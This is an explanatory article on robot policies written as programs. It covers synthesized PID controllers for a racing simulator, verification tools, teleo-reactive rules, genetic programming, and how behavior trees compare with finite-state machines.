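# Robot policies written as programs: how they are synthesized, read, edited and verified

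## What a programmatic policy is

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Learned policies are usually neural networks, whose thousands or millions of weights no one can read as a series of decisions. A programmatic policy is written as code, with branches, formulas and calls to other routines, so a person can follow it line by line.

Engineers have always programmed robots by hand. Research on programmatic policies is mostly about getting a computer to write the program, whether by search, by imitating a trained neural network or, more recently, with a language model. Researchers hope that code will make a robot's behavior easier to inspect, change and prove things about. A program can meet one of these goals and fail the others, although papers often introduce them together.

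### The learning problem

At any moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state: where everything is, how fast it moves, how slippery the floor is. The robot rarely has access to all of that. It gets observations, meaning whatever its sensors deliver, and it picks an action. The state then changes, partly by chance, and a scoring rule that the designer wrote pays out a number, the reward. For a simulated racing car, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, give the usual reward at each step as

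```
V·cos θ  −  |V·sin θ|  −  V·|d|
```

where V is the car's speed along its own axis, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the car's distance from the center line. Driving fast along the track earns reward, while driving across it or far from the middle costs some.

Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set the ordinary problem beside a version for programs. Written out, the two look like this:

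```
π* = arg max  E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]    over all policies π
e* = arg max  E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]    over the programs e that a sketch permits
```

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible random outcomes. A sketch here is a grammar that determines which programs are allowed. The two lines differ only in their set of candidates. Rajabpour and colleagues describe neural policies in the same terms, with the candidates being all possible weight settings for a chosen network architecture.

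Requiring the policy to be a program makes the problem a good deal harder. If no permitted program expresses the best policy, the search will never find it. Programs are also harder to improve through small adjustments than networks are. Changing a network weight slightly usually changes the behavior slightly, but replacing an "and" with an "or" in a program can make a competent driving policy leave the road at the first bend.

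### A program that drives a racing car

Verma and colleagues worked with The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), and they printed the programs that came out. The one for the gas pedal, which their search found by imitating a neural network on a track called Aalborg, reads as follows in a slightly lighter notation than the original:

```
if    0.001 − TrackPos > 0   and   0.001 + TrackPos > 0
then  3.97·(0.44 − RPM) + 0.01·sum5(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
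else  3.97·(0.40 − RPM) + 0.01·sum5(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
```

RPM and TrackPos are the latest readings of the engine's speed and the car's position across the track. In the original, peek(h, −1) is the newest entry in a sensor's history h, peek(h, −2) is the entry before it, and fold(+, …) is the sum, which covers the five latest readings. The program uses two of the 29 sensor histories it receives. These are probably the same 29 sensors that *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016) used as input to a neural driver in the same simulator: 19 range finders, four wheel speeds, three components of the car's velocity, and the car's angle, position and engine speed.

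The "then" and "else" lines are both proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, a standard device for holding some measured quantity at a target, as cruise control holds a car's speed. The controller starts from the error, which is the target minus the measurement, and adds up three terms. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula, for this same simulator, as

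```
command = Kp·(ε − o) + Ki·(sum of recent values of ε − o) + Kd·(previous o − o)
```

with ε for the target and o for the observation. The proportional term pushes harder the further the measurement is from the target. The integral term builds up when a small error persists, and so corrects an offset that the proportional term would tolerate. The derivative term opposes change: when the measurement is rising quickly, it eases off before the target is reached. The three K's, called gains, set how much each term counts.

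The "if" line in the racing program checks whether TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001. The simulator's manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), defines TrackPos as 0 on the center line, 1 at the left edge and −1 at the right edge. So the condition holds only when the car is less than a thousandth of half the track's width from the center line, which is five millimeters on a track ten meters wide.

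The "then" line holds the engine speed at 0.44 and the "else" line holds it at 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for 10,000 revolutions per minute, as in one Python interface to the simulator, the targets are 4,400 and 4,000. Suppose the engine has been steady at 0.40 and the car is exactly in the middle. The error is 0.04, the proportional term is 0.159, the integral term is 0.002 and the derivative term is zero, so the pedal goes down by 16 percent. If the engine speed then rises to 0.41 in a single step of 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the derivative term drops to −0.49 and the total becomes negative. The simulator clips the command to its legal range, which releases the pedal.

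This exercise shows things that are easy to miss when skimming the code. The derivative term dominates whenever the engine speed changes. The integral term is close to useless, since for a constant error it contributes about one eightieth as much as the proportional term. Because both lines have the same gains, their outputs always differ by 0.16, so the conditional only makes the policy press the pedal a little harder when the car is dead center.

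Verma's dissertation, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes a program of the same shape, with somewhat different constants, in plain English. The program accelerates if the car is "aligned with the axis of the track" and otherwise slows down. This summary is fair but could mislead. "Aligned" suggests the direction in which the car points, but the program tests only the car's position, so a car that skids sideways across the center line passes the test. Slowing down here means aiming for a slightly lower engine speed, which is not the same as a lower road speed if the gear changes. A second, simpler program steers the car using one PID controller on TrackPos, with a target of 0 and no conditional.

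### Synthesis, languages, sketches and primitives

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does what someone asks for. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the classical form, in which the request is a logical statement the program must satisfy. The request can also be a set of examples or, as with the racing car, a reward to maximize.

General-purpose languages such as Python allow far too many programs to search, so researchers design a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one class of tasks. The DSL determines what a policy can express. For example, a policy cannot repeat an action until something changes if the DSL has no loops, and it cannot use a sensor that the DSL has no function to read.

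A sketch narrows things further. The designers of the racing experiment believed that a good driver would switch among PID controllers, but they knew neither the gains nor the conditions for switching. Simplified a little, their sketch expresses just that:

```
C ::=  c1·P + c2·I + c3·D
B ::=  c0 + c1·(sensor 1) + … + ck·(sensor k) > 0   |   B or B   |   B and B
E ::=  C   |   if B then E else E
```

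Each line lists what can replace the symbol on its left, with vertical bars separating the alternatives. A program E is either a single controller C or a conditional containing further programs. A condition B compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero, or joins two such comparisons. The c's are blanks that the search fills with numbers. In the racing program, the search settled on one conditional and two controllers, although it could have nested up to five. The search depends heavily on the sketch. When Verma and colleagues removed it and searched their whole language, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

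A primitive is an operation that the language provides, so the policy can call it without defining it. In the dissertation's version, the PID controller is a primitive, so each branch is a single call with a few numbers in it. For a robot arm, the primitives might be "locate object" and "grasp". Primitives make programs short, but they also hide detail. A three-line program that calls "grasp" doesn't show how the fingers close, and if "grasp" is a neural network, the program is readable only down to that call.

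### Specifications and the tools that check them

Proving something about a policy requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what is to be proved. Verma and colleagues proved roughly this specification for the pedal program: if the last six readings of engine speed differ by less than 0.006 in total, two successive pedal commands differ by less than 0.49. Anyone can check the number by hand. The proportional and derivative terms together can change by at most (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32, the integral term hardly changes, and a switch between branches adds 0.16, for a total of about 0.48. The guarantee is modest, since 0.49 is about half the pedal's travel.

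For larger programs, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the arithmetic. It takes a list of logical and numerical conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. Checking a policy means giving the solver the policy together with the negation of its specification. If no values meet these conditions, the specification holds. Any values the solver finds are a specific case in which the policy fails.

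A statement about a single decision can be checked from the policy alone. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives an example for a small navigating robot: "With an obstacle directly ahead, never choose forward." "Never hit anything" is harder to prove because it covers everything that happens after the start, which also depends on how the robot moves when it carries out a command. The proof requires a plant model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the system being controlled). The proof holds for the model, and it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

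Model checking is one way to verify such statements. The tool takes a finite model of the policy and its environment, checks every run the model allows, and reports any that break the specification. Large models are difficult to check because the number of combinations to examine can grow exponentially. Other proofs use an inductive invariant, a set of states that the controlled system can never leave once it starts inside. Some designs also add a shield, a verified component that overrides unsafe actions while the robot runs.

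A policy does not have to be code to be verified, though code is easier to verify. When Verma and colleagues wrote, the verifiers for neural networks could not handle the network they had trained, which had three layers of 600 nodes each. The leading tool had been tried only on networks with at most 300 nodes per layer. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists more than a dozen methods that work on neural policies directly, but most of them check one decision at a time, and the exact ones can take exponential time in the worst case.

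### Inspecting, editing and checking

A person can *inspect* a policy if they can understand what the robot will do by reading the program. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, insist that the policy must therefore be not only code but also short enough for a person to read and work through, which rules out a decision tree with ten thousand branches. Much of the literature takes for granted that programmatic policies can be inspected. Verma and colleagues call their policies readable "by construction" and remark that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. Eight years later, *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a newer way to train such programs, still leaves verifying that they are easier to interpret to future work. The strictest test is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the policy's next action from the program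 and a state.

A person can *edit* a policy if they can change it and know beforehand what the change will do. How well they can do this depends on which effect they want to predict. Raising the target in the "then" line of the racing program from 0.44 to 0.50 increases the pedal value that line computes by 0.24 every time, up to the pedal's limit. The program's text doesn't show whether the car will then lap faster or spin off, because that also depends on the tires and the bends, which the program doesn't describe.

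A tool can *check* a policy if it can prove that the policy meets a specification, which doesn't require a human to read the policy.

A short invented program shows how far the three can come apart. It runs a delivery cart in a hospital corridor:

```
speed = f(distance, load)              # f adds up 400 learned terms
steer = trim + net(image)              # net is a large neural network; trim is 0
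if person_score(image) > 0.8: stop     # person_score is another neural network
```

A solver may well be able to prove that the line computing the speed keeps it below half a meter per second for every permitted distance and load. But no one can follow the line's 400 terms in their head, and anyone who changes one will also change the speed in situations they did not have in mind.

If a worn wheel makes the cart pull to the right, a technician can edit the steering line by setting trim to 0.1, which adds the same small correction to every steering command. But the technician can't tell from this line why the cart turns where it does, and proving that the cart avoids the walls would require a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce.

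Anyone can see from the last line that the cart stops when the detector's score for "person" goes above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 will make the cart stop more often, but only trials can show whether the extra stops are for nurses in dark uniforms or for coat stands. A solver can't prove that the cart stops for every person, because nobody knows how to define a person as a condition on pixels.

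## Early robot control programs, from teleo-reactive rules to evolved code

In most programming languages, a program that calls a subroutine waits until the subroutine returns. If a robot's program calls "drive to the cup" and someone takes the cup away, the robot keeps driving towards an empty spot unless the programmer wrote an interrupt for that case. In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers designed control programs that keep reacting while they run, and others looked for ways to generate control programs automatically. Later programmatic policies reuse many of their ideas.

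### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed writing the program as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. It re-evaluates the conditions continuously, so an action such as "drive forward" lasts only while its rule remains the first true one. Here is a four-rule program for fetching a cup, a simpler relative of Nilsson's own example, in which a simulated robot goes to a bar and grabs it:

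```
1.  holding the cup                     →  do nothing
2.  cup within reach and straight ahead →  grasp
3.  cup straight ahead                  →  drive forward
4.  always                              →  rotate
```

The program can respond when the cup moves or falls, even though it has no rules specifically for those events. Suppose the cup starts two meters behind the robot. Only rule 4 applies, so the robot rotates. Once it faces the cup, rule 3 takes over and it drives. If someone slides the cup to the left while the robot is driving, rule 3's condition becomes false, so the robot rotates until it faces the cup again and then drives on. If the cup later slips out of the gripper, rule 1's condition becomes false and the robot tries to retrieve it. If a bystander puts the cup in the gripper early, the robot stops because it has reached its goal.

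Nilsson gives two properties that make such a list work. The list has conditions K₁ to Kₘ and actions a₁ to aₘ, where K₁ is the goal. It has the *regression property* if each condition Kᵢ after K₁ is the weakest condition under which continuing aᵢ will eventually make some condition higher in the list true. In the cup program, rotating leads to rule 3, driving to rule 2, and grasping to rule 1. The list is *complete* if at least one condition is true in every situation, which "always" on the last line ensures.

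A rule list that is complete and has the regression property always reaches its goal if the robot makes no errors in sensing or acting. Completeness means that some rule is always active. The regression property means that the active rule's action eventually makes the condition of a higher rule true, so control moves up the list. With four rules, control reaches the top in at most three moves.

On a real robot, errors and interference from other people repeatedly return control to rules lower in the list. Nilsson argues that the robot will still eventually reach its goal if its actions usually have their normal effects, though he declines to define "usually" more precisely. The regression property also depends partly on the robot's surroundings. If a table stands between the robot and the cup, driving forward no longer brings the cup within reach, and the robot will push against the table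 indefinitely even though its program hasn't changed. Nilsson thought that a verifier with a model of the actions' effects could check the property and flag the rules that lack it.

An action can itself be a teleo-reactive program. Nilsson's program for walking around obstacles calls itself:

```
amble(place)
   at the place                    →  do nothing
   the way to the place is clear   →  goto(place)
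   always                          →  amble(a point to the side of the obstacle)
```

The robot continuously evaluates the conditions at every level, so if the obstacle moves out of the way, it abandons the detour and heads straight for the place. Most of these conditions are irrelevant at any given moment, so checking them all wastes a lot of computation. Nilsson considered this an acceptable tradeoff for programs that are easy to write.

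Nilsson's group used such programs to make simulated robots build structures from bars, and to make a real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors follow walls and corridors. Nilsson reports that the real robot coped with large sensor errors and with people deliberately trying to confuse it, but he gives no success rates. He also mentions the drawback that a program that recovers from disturbances often recovers from its own bugs too, so it can work rather well before anyone has finished debugging it. A robot's success is therefore weak evidence that its rules are right, and the remaining faults may only show up when a larger program calls the faulty one.

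The original language had little support for memory or for doing several things at once. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, Nilsson added rules that build a model of the world, along with a mechanism that deletes facts from it when current observations no longer support them. TeleoR, an extension described in Edinburgh Robotics' *Programming Robotic Agents*, lets several tasks share a robot's resources without blocking one another.

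### Layers, compiled circuits and partial programs

Rodney Brooks had introduced a different design, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. It stacks behaviors in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own. The bottom layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, the next make it wander, and the one above that send it towards distant places. A higher layer can replace the signals going into a lower one or block those coming out; otherwise the lower layer runs as before. Engineers can therefore get the bottom layer working before they add another. But the design doesn't include an argument like Nilsson's that each action leads towards a goal, and a reader has to trace the connections between layers to find out which one is controlling the robot. Nilsson found it fairly easy to translate subsumption programs into his notation. Behavior trees later generalized both designs.

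Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein automated more of the programming. In their situated automata approach, the programmer writes goals and rules for reducing them to simpler goals or actions, such as "to achieve φ, do α whenever ψ holds". A compiler searches through the rules and produces a circuit that runs the robot. This gives the programmer less control than a teleo-reactive program does, because the compiler determines part of the behavior. Since the compiler finishes before the robot starts, the circuit must also include parts for every contingency, whereas Nilsson's programs construct only what the current goal needs. The circuit may be hard to read, but programmers change the robot's behavior by editing the rules and recompiling.

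David Andre and Stuart Russell combined hand-written code with reinforcement learning in the early 2000s. Their programmer writes a *partial program*, which is ordinary code except that at certain *choice points* it lists several options without picking one. For a delivery robot it might look like this:

```
repeat forever:
    choose:   collect(a waiting parcel)   or   recharge()
```

The code for collecting and recharging can contain its own choice points, such as which corridor to take. Whenever the running program reaches a choice point, the robot picks an option and records the reward it earns afterwards. Over many runs, it learns a value for each option, which is the total reward to expect if it takes that option now and chooses well from then on. The value depends on both the state of the world and the current point in the program, because turning left may be good on the way to a parcel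 but bad on the way to the charger. With enough experience and an accurate record of these values, the robot learns the best policy that the partial program allows.

Choice points resemble the blanks in the sketch for the racing car, which Verma and colleagues' search filled with numbers and conditions visible in the program's text. In a partial program, however, the learned part is a table or function of values that sits outside the text. A reader can see that the robot will either collect a parcel or recharge, but has to consult the values to find the battery level at which it switches between the two.

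### Evolving programs

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the early 1990s, needs neither rules nor a partial program. The designer supplies a set of building blocks, such as sensor readings, comparisons, conditionals and motor commands, and a way to score the robot's behavior. The method then works as follows:

1. The computer generates a population of random programs, each stored as a tree whose branches are parts of expressions.
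2. It runs each program on the robot or in a simulator and gives it a score, called its fitness.
3. It chooses parents, with better programs more likely to be chosen. In tournament selection, for instance, it draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them.
4. It makes new programs, mostly by crossover, which swaps a randomly chosen branch of one parent for a branch of another. Occasionally it uses mutation, which replaces a branch with a new random one.
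5. It puts the new programs into the population and returns to step 2, until some program is good enough or time runs out.

Take two parents from an invented wall-following run, with distances in centimeters:

```
A:  if front < 20 then turn left else FORWARD
B:  if bumped then reverse else (IF RIGHT > 40 THEN TURN RIGHT ELSE FORWARD)
```

Swapping the parts in capitals gives two children. One is "if front < 20 then turn left, else if right > 40 then turn right, else forward", which is a plausible way to keep a wall on the robot's right. The other is "if bumped then reverse else forward", which is useless for following walls. Crossover chooses swaps without regard to whether they will help, so the method relies on trying many of them. Some recent systems use a language model to propose the edits instead.

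Koza applied the method to following the wall of an irregularly shaped room, a task for which a human programmer had already written a subsumption program. *Evolution of a subsumption architecture that performs a wall following task* (Koza, 1994) describes how selection and crossover produced another. The computer received no description of the task except the fitness measure. With James Rice, Koza also evolved a program that pushes a box from the middle of a room to the wall, a task that others had tackled with reinforcement learning. They argued that evolution needed less human help than reinforcement learning did. Both robots were simulated, so neither result shows that the programs would have worked with real wheels and noisy sensors.

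Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf moved the method onto a real robot, the Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled machine. Their system evolved machine code directly, which runs faster and takes less memory than program trees. In *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1995), the score had two parts. The "pain" part was the sum of the proximity sensors' readings, which rise near obstacles. The "pleasure" part rewarded driving straight and fast, since otherwise a robot could avoid all pain by standing still or spinning on the spot.

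The population had only 30 programs, and each test lasted 400 milliseconds. A run took 40 to 60 minutes, enough time for 6,000 to 9,000 tests. Floreano and Mondada (1994) had needed 65 hours to evolve neural networks for collision-free navigation on a Khepera. The robot didn't return to a fixed starting place between tests, so one program might start on open floor and the next in a corner. A single comparison was therefore often unfair, and the method depended on good programs winning more often over many comparisons.

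Much of that hour was spent waiting for the robot to move. Nordin and Banzhaf (1997), in *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming*, therefore stored the robot's past experiences in memory and let programs learn from those. The algorithm itself ran more than 2,000 times as fast, and the robot learned to avoid obstacles about 40 times as fast, in a minute and a half. Learning probably sped up so much less because the robot still has to collect its experiences in real time.

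Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. Much of the extra code does nothing. For example, a branch under "if front < 20 and front > 30" never runs, so crossover can chop it up without harming the program. Programs padded with such code are therefore more likely to have children that still work. Koza limited the depth of his trees, usually to 6 levels at the start and 17 after crossover, but a tree 17 levels deep can have over a hundred thousand nodes, so the limit alone doesn't keep a program short enough to read. Other researchers subtract points for length.

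Fitness reflects only the situations in which a program ran, so code that does nothing during training may do something elsewhere. Suppose an evolved wall follower includes "if right > 300 then reverse". In a room three meters wide, the condition is never true, so selection does not act against the line. In a larger hall, the robot will suddenly back up. Craig Reynolds found in 1994 that adding noise to a simulated vehicle's sensors and steering discouraged brittle strategies. *An Online Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot* notes that earlier work evaluated programs in simulation and had difficulties with learning tasks on a real robot.

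Nordin and Banzhaf report that their evolved code kept working when someone moved the obstacles or put the robot in a completely different environment. *An Online Method* adds a second task, following an object, and claims good generalization from trials in two physical environments. These results are encouraging, but two environments aren't many, and avoiding obstacles by reacting to proximity sensors changes little from one place to the next.

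### Learning lists of rules

Teleo-reactive programs also seemed well suited to learning. A planner that works backwards from a goal produces a chain of conditions and actions with the regression property, so it can generate the rules. Nilsson suggested extending the program whenever the robot met a situation that no condition covered, and deleting conditions that rarely came true. He cited early unpublished work by Scott Benson as a sign that planners could generate such programs effectively. The planner needs to know what each action does, and Benson later had the robot learn this from experience. When Dongkyu Choi and Pat Langley's 2005 system solved a problem by planning, it stored the solution to each subproblem as a new skill, with the conditions for starting it, and could reuse the skill without planning again.

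Rules can also be learned from example situations if someone supplies the right action for each. A teleo-reactive list is nearly identical to a decision list, in which the first true condition determines the answer. If every condition combines at most a fixed number of yes-or-no features, the number of examples needed to learn the list grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, compared decision lists with neural networks in a setting where nobody supplies the right answers. They rebuilt a simulated world that David Ackley and Michael Littman had published in the early 1990s, in which creatures on a grid of 100 by 100 squares look for plants and hide from carnivores in trees. In the original, a small network picks each creature's moves. A second network,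 which the creature inherits and cannot change, judges how good its situation is, and the first network learns to repeat moves that improve this judgment. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with soft decision lists of two clauses each. In the list that picks the moves, the clauses have the weights

```
clause 1:   g₁
clause 2:   (1 − g₁)·g₂          where  g = σ(w₁·x₁ + … + w₂₈·x₂₈ − τ)
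```

The x's are the creature's 28 inputs, the w's and the threshold τ are learned, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If g₁ is 0.7 and g₂ is 0.6, the first clause's preferences count for 0.7 and the second's for 0.18. The remaining 0.12 goes to no clause, so the list isn't complete in Nilsson's sense.

Across 4,000 trials of each design, populations with decision lists survived for an average of 1,277 steps and populations with networks for 1,075. The simulation stopped at 2,000 steps, which cut short 902 of the decision-list trials and 479 of the network trials, so the true gap is probably larger. Populations with decision lists that learned but didn't evolve survived for 1,149 steps, longer than those with networks that both learned and evolved.

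The networks were a weak baseline, though. Creatures whose networks evolved without learning survived for 837 steps, fewer than the 864 for creatures that moved at random. The networks had a single layer, as in the original, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo didn't try larger ones. The decision lists also replaced the networks in judging the situation, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the lists to pick moves.

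Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe their lists as potentially more interpretable but leave the interpretation, which may not be easy, for later. Nilsson had already suggested in 1994 that conditions could be weighted sums compared with a threshold, so that a neural network could implement and perhaps learn the list. But a person can check a condition like "cup straight ahead" by looking at the robot, while a sum of 28 weighted inputs has to be calculated. In a soft list, the second clause also has some influence even when the first has most of it.

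## Behavior trees and finite-state machines

A robot that fetches things needs behaviors such as searching, driving and grasping, and a program that decides when to switch between them. For a long time, most programmers wrote this program as a finite-state machine. Many now use a behavior tree, which computer game developers invented to control their characters.

### A state machine that fetches a ball

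A finite-state machine is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. Each state has an action, which the robot performs for as long as the machine stays there. Transitions specify which inputs move the machine from one state to another. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, define the machine by two functions:

```
next state  =  δ(input, current state)
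action      =  ℓ(current state)
```

The inputs are facts such as "ball in view", which other software has already extracted from the sensor readings.

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, use the example of a robot that has to find a ball, pick it up and put it in a bin, or wait for a human operator if it can't. A machine for this task needs six states, one of them for waiting. If nothing goes wrong, the robot passes through the other five:

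```
find ball      →  approach ball    when the ball is in view
approach ball  →  grasp ball       when the ball is within reach
grasp ball     →  approach bin     when the ball is in the gripper
approach bin   →  place ball       when the bin is within reach
```

Suppose that while the robot drives to the bin, a person takes the ball out of its gripper and drops it on the floor. No transition out of "approach bin" covers this, so the robot drives on and opens an empty gripper over the bin. The programmer has to add a transition to "approach ball" if the ball is still in view and another to "find ball" if it has rolled away. "Place ball" needs the same two transitions, because the ball can also fall at the last moment.

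### One tick of a behavior tree

A behavior tree for the same task, adapted from Colledanchise and Ögren's, looks like this:

```
fallback
    ball in bin?
    sequence
        fallback:   ball located?         or   find ball
        fallback:   ball within reach?    or   approach ball
        fallback:   ball in gripper?      or   grasp ball
        fallback:   bin within reach?     or   approach bin
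        place ball
    call for help
```

The leaves of the tree are conditions (the lines with question marks) and actions (such as "find ball" and "place ball"). The other nodes control which leaves run.

At regular intervals, the root receives a signal called a tick and passes it down to its children. Each node that receives the tick immediately returns one of three values to its parent. *Success* means that a condition is true or an action has achieved its aim, and *failure* means that the condition is false or the action can't be completed. *Running* means that an action is still under way. The control nodes combine these values as follows:

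- A *sequence* ticks its children in order. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and returns the same value. If every child succeeds, it returns success.
- A *fallback*, which some authors call a selector, also ticks its children in order, but stops at the first one that returns success or running. It returns failure only if every child fails.
- A *parallel* node ticks all its children. With N children and a threshold M, it returns success if at least M of them succeed, failure if more than N − M fail, and running otherwise.
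- A *decorator* has a single child and changes its result, for instance by swapping success and failure or by returning failure when the child takes too long.

Suppose the robot is halfway to the bin with the ball in its gripper. The tick first reaches "ball in bin?", which returns failure, so the root ticks the sequence. The first three conditions in the sequence are true, so their fallbacks return success without ticking any actions. "Bin within reach?" is false, so the fourth fallback ticks "approach bin", which keeps the wheels turning and returns running. That value passes up through the fallback and the sequence to the root. The tick does not reach "place ball" or "call for help".

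Now the person takes the ball and drops it two meters away. On the next tick, "ball within reach?" returns failure and the second fallback ticks "approach ball". "Approach bin" no longer receives a tick, so it stops. If the ball has rolled out of sight, "ball located?" fails and the robot starts searching. If the search fails too, the sequence returns failure and the root moves on to "call for help".

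Like Nilsson's teleo-reactive rules, the tree needs no code specifically for dropped balls. But a teleo-reactive program can handle an action's failure only if the programmer writes a condition that detects it, whereas in a tree, a failed action returns failure to its parent, which tries something else. A subtree returns the same three values as a single action, so a programmer can replace "grasp ball" with a whole tree without changing the rest.

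The tree doesn't show when an action returns success. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of an "unlock door" action on a door that is already unlocked. Depending on how it is coded, the action may succeed at once or try to turn the key further and fail. They advise writing the intended result as a condition next to each action, as most lines of the ball tree do.

### Thirty transitions or one more subtree

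A state machine that can respond to any change at any time may need a transition from every state to every other one. With n states that makes n(n − 1) transitions, or 30 for the six states of the ball robot. If the programmer adds a seventh state for recharging the battery, the number rises to 42. The 12 new transitions each need a condition, and the old conditions need checking again, because two transitions out of the same state must not apply at once. In the tree, the programmer adds one line at the top of the sequence:

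```
        fallback:   battery above 20%?    or   recharge
```

The position of this line gives recharging priority over everything below it.

Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition in a finite-state machine to the "go to" statement in early programming languages, which jumps to another part of the program and doesn't come back. A tick in a behavior tree works more like a function call. Control returns to the parent, which determines what happens next, so an action doesn't need to specify what follows it.

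Thirty is the worst case, and there are ways to avoid it. Hierarchical state machines group states so that one transition can lead out of a whole group, although the states inside a group may still need connections to one another. A designer can also send every state back to a central state that picks the next behavior, but that state then does what a tree would do. Trees, like teleo-reactive programs, have the disadvantage that they keep checking many conditions, which is unnecessary in a factory cell where nothing unexpected happens. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make fewer mistakes with trees.

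### Trees as a general form

In their book, Colledanchise and Ögren prove that behavior trees generalize several older designs, meaning that for any program in the older form there is a tree that behaves the same way. The conversions are short:

```
rules K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …      fallback( sequence(K₁, a₁), sequence(K₂, a₂), … )
if P then A else B             fallback( sequence(P, A), B )
prioritized controllers        fallback( highest priority, next highest, … )
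```

The top line converts a teleo-reactive program. The middle line converts one branch point of a decision tree, and repeating it converts the whole tree. This works only if A always returns running, because if A failed, B would start even though P is true. The bottom line converts a subsumption architecture if each controller returns running when it needs the motors and failure when it doesn't. Colledanchise and Ögren also prove the result for sequential compositions, chains of controllers in which each brings the robot to a situation the next can handle. Their journal article, *How Behavior Trees Modularize Hybrid Control Systems* (2017), analyzes which properties of two trees carry over when a designer combines them into a larger one.

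Colledanchise and Ögren write that trees and state machines can also reproduce each other's behavior. Biggar and colleagues show that this depends on whether the tree has a variable that it can write to and read later. They treat any switching program as a function f from everything the program has received so far to an action. They call the program *reactive* if only the latest input matters:

```
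f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ)  =  r(xₙ)
```

A behavior tree without memory starts again from the root on each tick, so it is reactive. Teleo-reactive rules and decision trees are also reactive, and all three can express exactly the same behaviors. One can convert any reactive program into a list of rules by writing a separate rule for every possible input, but the list would be hard to read. State machines can express more, because the current state carries information about earlier inputs.

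### What a tree without memory cannot do

The recharging line above has a flaw that illustrates the difference. A robot should start charging when its battery falls below 20 percent and continue until the battery is full, so the right action at 50 percent depends on whether it was already charging. A tree without memory chooses the same action either way if its inputs are the same. With the condition "battery above 20%?", the robot leaves the charger at 21 percent and soon has to turn back. A state machine stays in its charging state until the battery is full.

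Sometimes another input solves the problem, such as a contact that detects whether the robot is docked. Otherwise the tree needs memory. A fallback *with memory* skips the children that have already failed until the fallback itself returns success or failure. Once "battery above 20%?" has failed, the fallback ticks only "recharge", which returns success when the battery is full. A sequence with memory skips children that have succeeded. A programmer has to use it with care, because a tree for carrying a ball would no longer check whether the ball is still in the gripper.

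Colledanchise and Ögren regard memory nodes as shorthand, since a tree can achieve the same behavior with extra conditions. But those conditions have to depend on what happened earlier, so they also require memory.

Biggar and colleagues prove that memory nodes make trees more expressive but still less expressive than state machines. Their proof uses a machine with three states, which could control a robot that drills rows of holes:

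```
load part           →  drill               on success
drill               →  move to next hole   on success
move to next hole   →  drill               on success
move to next hole   →  load part           on failure (no holes left)
```

If the drill slips and returns failure, this machine stays in "drill" and tries again. In a tree, the failure travels up to the root and clears the memory nodes on the way, so on the next tick the robot goes back to loading a part. Biggar and colleagues also allow a decorator that keeps returning success once its child has succeeded, but this doesn't help because the decorator stops changing after enough repetitions. They leave open whether other extensions would let a tree match the machine.

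A behavior tree with a freely writable variable can do everything a state machine can. The variable v holds the number of the current state, and the tree has one branch for each state, which checks v, performs the action and writes the next number. Such a tree is harder to read than the state machine it copies, because the order of its branches no longer matters and a reader can't understand one branch without knowing which others set v to its number. Biggar and colleagues therefore recommend writing the state machine itself when behavior depends on the past. Even a single condition about the past can make a tree harder to read. A person can check "if the door is open" by looking at the door, but needs to know what the robot did earlier to check "if I have opened the door".

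### Learning and planning trees

Genetic programming suits behavior trees because every subtree returns one of the same three values, so crossover can replace any subtree with any other and the tree will still run. A state moved between finite-state machines, by contrast, may have transitions to states that don't exist in the new machine. Like other evolved programs, evolved trees accumulate useless parts. For example, if the first child of a fallback is "drive forward" and it never returns failure, the second child never receives a tick. Colledanchise and Ögren's version of the method prunes subtrees that have no effect. Other researchers have evolved trees for robot swarms, and *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) cites several of them.

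A planner can build a tree backwards from the goal. Colledanchise and Ögren show the idea with a small mobile robot that has to put a green cube in a goal area. The tree begins with a condition and an action that makes it true, preceded by what that action requires:

```
fallback
    cube in goal area?
    sequence:   holding cube?    near goal area?    place cube
```

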